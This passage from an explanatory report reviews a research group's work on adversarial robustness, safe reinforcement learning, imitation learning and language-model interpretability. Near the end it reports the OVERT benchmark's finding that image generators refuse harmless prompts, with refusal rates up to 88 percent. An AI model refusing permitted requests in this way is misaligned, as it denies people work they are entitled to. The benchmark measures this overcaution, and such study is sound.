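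Both methods used the same two models on CIFAR-100: a ResNet-152 pretrained on a large image collection, and a WideResNet-70-16 that other researchers had trained for robustness with the help of generated images. Adaptive smoothing faced ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, which change each color value by at most about 3 percent of its range. Bai and colleagues list its result beside that of MixedNUTS:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Parameters (millions) | Billions of operations per image |
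|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model alone | 91.38% | 0% | 232.6 | 30.00 |
| Robust model alone | 75.22% | 42.67% | 266.9 | 77.56 |
| Adaptive smoothing | 85.21% | 38.72% | 567.4 | 117.31 |
| MixedNUTS | 83.08% | 41.80% | 499.5 | 107.56 |

MixedNUTS gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy over the robust model and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy, which is a very good trade for a method that requires no new training. Collecting the margins took about an hour of attacks on 1,000 images, and the search for the three numbers and *a* then took under ten seconds on a laptop. The gains are smaller where robust models are already accurate. On ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 78.92 to 81.48 percent and robust accuracy fell from 59.56 to 58.50 percent.

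Both models have to run on every image, so MixedNUTS needs 39 percent more computation than the robust model alone on CIFAR-100 and about twice as much on ImageNet, where the two models are of similar size.

These robust accuracies are not certificates, and they can depend heavily on the attack used. In a smaller CIFAR-100 experiment, the robust model alone scored 36.98 percent under AutoAttack. Adaptive smoothing scored 32.94 percent when its mixing network had trained on attacks from the AutoAttack set, but 23.54 percent when it had trained on weaker attacks. Attackers can also target a network that chooses the value of a, and the proof covers such a network only if the designer sets a lower limit on a. MixedNUTS has a fixed a, but its reshaping can hide the gradients that attackers follow. When the attack bypassed the reshaping, the measured accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 42.97 to 41.80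 percent, and Bai and colleagues report the lower figure.

At the time of submission, adaptive smoothing ranked second for robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. MixedNUTS ranked second on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and third on CIFAR-10. These ranks are from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how the methods rank today. They also don't show that others use the methods, since the group submitted MixedNUTS itself. MixedNUTS extends adaptive smoothing, but Bai and Sojoudi are authors of both, so this isn't outside use. One co-author of adaptive smoothing was from Scale AI, but that doesn't mean the company uses it.

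Better evidence comes from OODRobustBench, an outside benchmark by Li, Wang, Sitawarin and Spratling for attacks that differ from those used in training. According to Bai and colleagues, Li and colleagues found that the mixed classifier had the best robustness of the many models they tested and that it beat its own robust component. Zhao, Wang and Wei also combined an accurate and a robust model in 2023, but they trained a single new network to imitate both. Their idea is related to mixing, but the resemblance alone doesn't show that they took it from the group.

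### Projecting before smoothing

Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, use the fact that natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images. An image with d values can often be rebuilt quite well from p numbers, where p is much smaller than d. The method finds the p directions in which the training images vary most (their principal components) and makes them the columns of a matrix U. For an image x, it computes the p numbers Uᵀx, makes noisy copies of them, rebuilds an image from each copy and classifies it.

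Ordinary smoothing theory gives a certified radius R in the small space. A disturbance δ of the original image moves the projected point by Uᵀδ, so the answer can't change as long as ‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R. Any part of δ that the projection removes has no effect, so the certified region is a cylinder, with a ball of radius R in the directions that the method keeps and no limit in the directions that it discards.

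For example, suppose a picture has two pixels with values between 0 and 1, the input is in the middle, only the first pixel is kept, and R = 0.1. The certified region is a strip 0.2 wide and 1 high, so its area is 0.2, more than six times the 0.031 area of an ordinary disc of radius 0.1. But the certified radius is still 0.1, because changing the first pixel by slightly more than that may flip the answer, and an attacker who is free to choose a direction will change that pixel.

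On CIFAR-10, projected smoothing had a median certified volume of 10^−3175, compared with 10^−4377 for standard smoothing. That is 1,202 orders of magnitude larger, or a factor of about 2.5 for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Clean accuracy was 85.8 percent, two points lower than with standard smoothing. The volume was also 706 orders of magnitude larger than that of ANCER, which fits the shape of the noise to each input. This comparison favored ANCER because it left out a correction that ANCER needs for its certificates to be valid. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers that is easier to compress, the volume was 2,453 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's. However, the radii in the projected space were similar to those of standard smoothing in the original space.

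The directions that projection discards are a weakness in ordinary networks. When Pfrommer and colleagues restricted an attack to directions in which the images hardly vary, it could still fool an unprotected classifier about as often as an unrestricted attack, but it needed disturbances about four times as large. Projection therefore blocks an attack that works but is much less efficient than those it leaves open.

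Projected smoothing uses the same U and noise for every input. If the noise instead varied from input to input, an attacked image might be classified by a different smoothed classifier from the one certified at the clean image. Pfrommer and colleagues count locally biased smoothing among the methods that generally need the noise to stay constant nearby for their certificates to be valid. The main practical limit of projected smoothing is measuring the volume of the certified region, which takes about 16 more seconds per CIFAR-10 image and needed more memory than they had for ImageNet. Checking whether a particular disturbance lies inside the region takes only a matrix multiplication.

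A later paper by Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, has a similar aim. Its method, UCAN, gives each pixel its own amount of noise, either in a fixed pattern or in amounts that a small network chooses. UCAN doesn't use projected smoothing, because its theorem requires an invertible noise matrix and a projection discards information and so has no inverse. The similar aim is therefore not evidence that others have adopted projected smoothing.

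Hong and colleagues' analysis supports the distinction between volume and radius. If standard smoothing gives radius R and pixel i has noise scale σ_i, the certified radius is R times the smallest σ_i, while their volume measure is R times the geometric mean of all the σ_i. With two pixels, R = 1, and scales of 0.5 and 2, the volume measure stays at 1 but the radius falls to 0.5. They therefore treat volume as an auxiliary measure and radius as the stricter one.

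### Protecting one class with a convex function

A spammer wants spam to pass as ordinary mail and has no reason to make ordinary mail look like spam. Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use this asymmetry in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*. They certify only the class that an attacker wants to escape, such as spam or malware, which lets them replace smoothing and relaxations with a short formula.

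Their classifier first applies a simple feature map φ, then a convex function g, and reports the protected class when g(φ(x)) > 0. To keep g convex, they build it as a ReLU network whose weights between hidden layers are never negative. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent planes. So if the tangent plane at an input is still positive at some other point, g must be positive there too. Moving a distance r in feature space lowers the plane by at most r·‖∇g‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual norm (the largest entry of the gradient for ℓ1 disturbances, the Euclidean length for ℓ2, and the sum of absolute entries for ℓ∞). If φ stretches distances by at most a factor K, the certified radius is

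r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (K·‖∇g(φ(x))‖*).

Let g(x) = x² − 1 with no feature map, so K = 1. At x = 2, g has value 3 and slope 4, so the certified radius is 3/4. The tangent line 4x − 5 reaches zero at x = 1.25, but g reaches zero at x = 1, so the true distance to the boundary is 1. The certified radius is valid but a quarter smaller than the true distance, because the curve bends away from its tangent.

The same function shows why the guarantee covers only one of the two classes. At x = 0, the answer is the other class, since g(0) = −1. The tangent there is flat, so it shows only that g is at least −1 everywhere. That bound doesn't show how far x can move before g becomes positive, so it gives no certificate.

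Convexity also restricts what the classifier can represent. Without a feature map, the inputs outside the protected class must form a convex set, as the interval from −1 to 1 does in the example. Pfrommer and colleagues found that this restriction needn't be severe for high-dimensional inputs such as images. They showed that some input-convex network classifies every cat and dog in the CIFAR-10 training set correctly, but training hasn't found one. Without the feature map, their trained network reached only 73.4 percent accuracy on the same images, and they leave the gap as an open problem. Their feature map for this task adds each pixel's absolute distance from the average, which allows less restrictive boundaries.

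They tested the design on cats against dogs, threes against eights in MNIST, shirts against T-shirts, and one family of malware against other malware files. In the ℓ1-norm, its certified radii were similar to or larger than those of every competing method. On malware, they were about a hundred times as large as those of the smoothing methods. Each pixel of a malware "image" stands for one byte, so with an ℓ1 radius of r, an attacker who rewrites up to r bytes in any way still cannot escape detection. The researchers doubt that this has immediate practical value, because a harmless change such as reordering unrelated instructions can alter far more bytes than the radius covers.

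For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ disturbances, the radii were comparable with those of other methods but not the best, possibly because of the formula used to calculate them. The ℓ1 radius is calculated by dividing by the largest entry of the gradient, which tends to shrink as an image gets more pixels and the classifier relies less on any one of them. For ℓ∞, the divisor is the sum of all the entries, which grows.

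The clearest advantage is speed, since computing a certificate requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. Certification took about 0.003 seconds per malware file, compared with 112 to 115 seconds for Gaussian, Laplacian and uniform smoothing. On the image tasks it took under 0.002 seconds, compared with 2 to 6 seconds for those smoothing methods and 6 to 9 seconds for α,β-CROWN to check a single property. Cayley layers, a method designed for the ℓ2-norm, were even faster on MNIST. The certificate is also deterministic, so it avoids smoothing's small probability of error.

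The main method handles only two classes and protects only one of them. A threshold controls how readily the classifier reports the protected class. Raising it enlarges the certified radii but causes more false alarms. At the extreme, the classifier labels every input as malware, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. The experiments avoid this by setting the threshold so that both classes have equal clean accuracy. An appendix suggests ways to combine several of these classifiers to handle more classes, but includes only a small demonstration on malware.

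The adaptive smoothing and MixedNUTS papers both cite the feature-convex networks, but they come from the same group, so the citations don't show outside use. Pfrommer and colleagues have also released their code, so a malware or spam researcher could test the design without rebuilding it, but the release isn't evidence that anyone has adopted the networks.

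## What did the group add to safe control, and where has its research moved since?

A certificate covers a network's answer to one input at a time. Controllers need a different kind of guarantee, because each action changes the next input and a mistake may not cause harm until several steps later. The part of Pfrommer's dissertation on safe control covers controllers that learn by trial and error and controllers that copy an expert.

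### A planner that corrects the policy

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy, the rule that picks an action in each state. This works in a simulator, but a real drone may crash while it is still learning. Wabersich and Zeilinger had earlier put a safety filter between the policy and the machine to replace dangerous actions with safe ones. But the rewards then come from the filtered actions, so training does little to improve the policy, which can keep steering toward the safety limit while the filter corrects it. The filter also takes a lot of computation and has to stay on after training.

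Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, designed a filter that engineers can remove once training ends. They call it a safety guide, and the paper appeared at a control conference in 2022. It assumes a system that follows s_{t+1} = As_t + Ba_t, where s_t is the state, a_t is the action and the designer knows the matrices A and B. The safe set consists of all states that satisfy r linear inequalities, u_i·s ≤ v_i. Each time step then goes as follows:

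1. The policy proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions, with some spread so that the agent explores.
2. The guide plans H steps ahead. It chooses a Gaussian for the first action and fixed values for the later ones, and uses A and B to predict the mean and spread of each future state.
3. Among the plans that respect the safety limits, it picks the one whose first action distribution is closest to the proposal (in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ). A proposal that is already safe stays as it is.
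4. The agent draws its action from the corrected distribution, and the guide plans afresh at the next step.

At every planned step, the probability of leaving the safe set must stay below a tolerance ε. The last planned state must also lie, with probability above 1 − ε, in a smaller terminal set where suitable controls can keep the system indefinitely. Without the terminal set, a plan could end with the drone still above the ground but falling too fast to stop.

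To keep the problem convex, the guide gives each inequality an equal share of the tolerance, ε/r. The predicted state is Gaussian, so each limit becomes

u_i·μ + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε/r)·σ_i ≤ v_i,

where μ is the predicted mean and σ_i is the standard deviation of u_i·s. With three limits and ε = 0.01, the multiplier is about 2.71. If the drone may tilt by at most 0.45 radians and the predicted tilt has a standard deviation of 0.05, the mean tilt can be at most about 0.31. When no plan meets all the limits, the guide relaxes them and penalizes violations instead.

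Training maximizes the average of r(s, a) − β·d(s), where r(s, a) is the reward, d(s) is the squared distance between the proposed and corrected distributions, and β > 0 sets the weight of the penalty. This penalizes the policy whenever the guide corrects its proposed distribution.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem is that a policy which maximizes this objective needs no corrections, except perhaps in states that it reaches with probability zero. If the best policy did need corrections in states it visits, it could be replaced with its corrected version. The agent was already taking the corrected actions, so its reward would stay the same, but the penalty would disappear. The new policy would then score higher, so the original could not have been the best. Because the reward does not change, the argument works for any positive β.

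Besides the known linear dynamics and the terminal set, the theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the network can approximate any Gaussian policy as closely as needed. Without the assumption about approximation, the network might be unable to imitate its corrected version. "Safe" here means that the guide has nothing to correct, so a small chance of a violation remains.

The theorem doesn't cover suboptimal policies, which gradient training can easily produce. Such a policy may still depend on the guide, and if the guide were removed, the policy's uncorrected actions would take effect. Designers can compute d(s) in any state to see where the policy still needs correction. They can also leave the guide on and accept the extra computation.

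A wrong model is more dangerous because it causes errors in the guide too. In the paper's drone example, the maximum upward acceleration is 2, so a drone descending at speed 1 can stop within a distance of 0.25. If the real motors produce a third less acceleration, it needs 0.375. The guide could then allow descents that hit the ground, the policy would learn to match the guide, and d(s) could be zero throughout the descent. The tolerance ε doesn't protect against this because it covers only the randomness that the policy adds for exploration, not wind or modeling errors.

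Another proposition bounds the expected number of unsafe states over T steps of training by εT. With ε = 0.01 and a million steps, the bound still allows an expected 10,000 unsafe states. The proof also seems to treat ε as the chance that an action leads to trouble anywhere in the plan, whereas the guide applies ε to each planned step separately. Adding up the risks over a 15-step plan would give a bound up to 15 times as large. Pfrommer and colleagues' practical remedy is to shrink the safe sets slightly, which leaves room to recover from a bad action.

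They tested the method on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. The reward favored hovering low and near the center, so the highest-reward positions were close to the ground limit. The guide planned 15 steps ahead with ε = 0.01 and β = 1.5. There were no violations during a million training steps, and the trained policies still flew for the full 250 steps of an episode after the guide was removed.

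The simulator used the same kind of linear model as the guide, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the model is wrong. The reported results come from the best five of ten training runs. Pfrommer and colleagues describe this as common practice, but the other five would have been more informative about imperfect training, where the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Finding signals that mislead an imitator

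Imitation learning avoids trial and error by training a network on recordings of an expert. In its simplest form, behavior cloning, the network learns to predict the expert's action from camera images. In a well-known example of failure, adapted from a 2019 paper by De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the light can predict braking very well, but it drives badly because it relies on the light instead of the pedestrians. Covering the light fixes the problem, but someone has to know to cover it.

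Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) automate this step in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. Earlier methods for removing such signals generally required querying the expert or knowing the expert's reward. Theirs requires only control over how each episode starts, which an experimenter usually has.

First, a separate network compresses each image into a few numbers, ideally one for each independent feature of the scene. The experimenter then starts many expert episodes from random states. The method masks an image feature unless some variable of the starting state, such as speed, is statistically dependent on both that feature in the first image and an expert action soon afterward. It uses the first image because later in an episode almost everything is correlated through shared history. At the start, the only shared cause is whatever set up the episode, and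 choosing the state at random removes that source of correlation.

One test used CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. Pfrommer and colleagues added a square to each image and colored it according to the previous force on the cart. The first image had no previous force, so they chose the color at random. That color therefore had no link to the starting state, and the method masked it. The pole's angle affects both the image and the expert's push, so the method kept features that show it.

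The theory assumes that the system and the expert's rule don't change over time, that the expert responds only to features that carry information about the true state, and that any response comes within a fixed number of steps. It also needs a technical smoothness condition. Under these assumptions and with unlimited episodes, Pfrommer and colleagues prove that the method never masks a feature that the expert uses. They also prove that with random starts the method catches every misleading feature it would catch with natural starts, and they describe a class of systems in which only random starts reveal the misleading feature.

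This guarantee is one-sided, because the method may still keep a misleading feature. If the brake light also came on whenever the car started at high speed, the light would depend on speed, which would affect braking, so the method would keep the light. With limited data, the method uses a threshold to determine which dependences count, so it could also miss a weak but real cause.

The second test was Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, with a red dot whose position showed the previous torques. On both tasks, the masked policy did much better than plain behavior cloning over five runs. It did nearly as well as covering the misleading signal by hand, although a gap remained on Reacher. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect compression that mixed features. Such mixing is a serious limitation for real camera footage, where a single number may combine the brake light with something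 the driver needs to see.

### Who has used the control methods

There is little evidence that later work has taken up the safety guide paper. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (2024) and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) both list it among their references, but a listing alone doesn't show that they compare against it, extend it or use it. The group's own imitation paper also cites it, to support a remark that reinforcement learning is hard to carry out where safety is critical.

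Outside uptake of the imitation method is unconfirmed, as is any use of either method on hardware. The group's own experiments were all simulations.

### The move to language and generative models

Since 2024, the group and its former students have worked increasingly on language models and on systems that generate images or sound. Most of this work measures how models behave. Its proofs are about training algorithms or simplified models, so they don't certify the output of a deployed system.

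In *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Gautam, Park and colleagues (2024) estimate which way to adjust a model's weights by nudging them all in a random direction and its opposite and comparing the losses. They reduce the noise in these estimates with an occasional pass over the whole training set. On text-generating models, their method needed at most half the memory of ordinary gradient methods, and its test accuracy was up to 20 percent higher than that of MeZO, an earlier method of the same kind. They also prove that their method converges. Gautam did this work during an internship at Amazon.

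*Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024) is about search engines that use a language model to rank products. Pfrommer's dissertation covers this topic in its part on interpretability.

Bai's *DRAGON* (2025) tunes diffusion models, which generate an output from noise in many small steps, using rewards that can score a whole set of outputs together. Bai's ML Anthology page lists Jonah Casebeer, Sojoudi and Nicholas Bryan as co-authors. In the paper's tests, two versions tuned for aesthetics scored 0 percent on a diversity measure, compared with 50 percent for the original model with the same 40 generation steps.

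Yixiao Huang and Sojoudi co-authored two NeurIPS 2025 papers. One of them, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), measured how often image generators refuse harmless requests, such as a picture of fireworks destroying buildings in the game Minecraft. Its benchmark has 4,600 harmless prompts and 1,785 harmful ones. Models that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898. On harmless prompts about private individuals, refusal rates ranged from 0 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to 88 percent for the web version of DALL-E 3.

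In the other paper, *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025), Huang, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on facts about invented people. Some of these people had two linked facts, such as living in Paris and speaking French. When the models had learned only the first fact about a person, they inferred the second. They did much the same when the link was arbitrary, such as one between a sport and a type of music. For those pairs, the answer matching the trained link had an average rank between 0.17 and 1.28 among ten candidates, where 0 is the top. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that one mechanism produces both useful generalization and false inferences. They explain this mechanism theoretically in a single-layer transformer, where gradient descent favors weights that link the two facts.

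The group's newest line of work tests claims about what happens inside language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that people can name what each feature stands for. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic explanations of these features tend to be too broad. They exposed the problem by testing each explanation on sentences that closely resemble the ones that activate the feature. (This is George Ma, not Ziye Ma.)

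The follow-up, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, ICML 2026), has both a theorem and measurements. Other researchers had identified "reasoning features" by finding features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But reasoning text also contains telltale words like "wait", and the theorem explains why an autoencoder's features may capture those words. The sparsity penalty shrinks every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose that amount is 0.1, the telltale word has strength 1 in a single direction, and the rest of the reasoning has the same total strength spread over 400 directions. The word keeps 0.9 of its strength. The other coordinates are typically about 0.05 each, so most become zero, and on average at most about 5 percent of their combined energy remains.

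The theorem covers an idealized decoder, and Ma and colleagues use it to motivate their experiments rather than to prove anything about real models. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated 45 to 90 percent of the candidate features. For the remaining features they analyzed, a language model wrote counterexamples, including paraphrases that kept the reasoning but suppressed the feature. No feature reliably tracked reasoning across all the tests.

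George Ma's *Publications* page also lists SpecAgent, a 2026 paper about a code completion tool, which Sojoudi did not co-author. The tool explores a software repository in advance so that it doesn't have to search while the programmer waits. In tests, it raised the accuracy of generated code by up to 11 percentage points.
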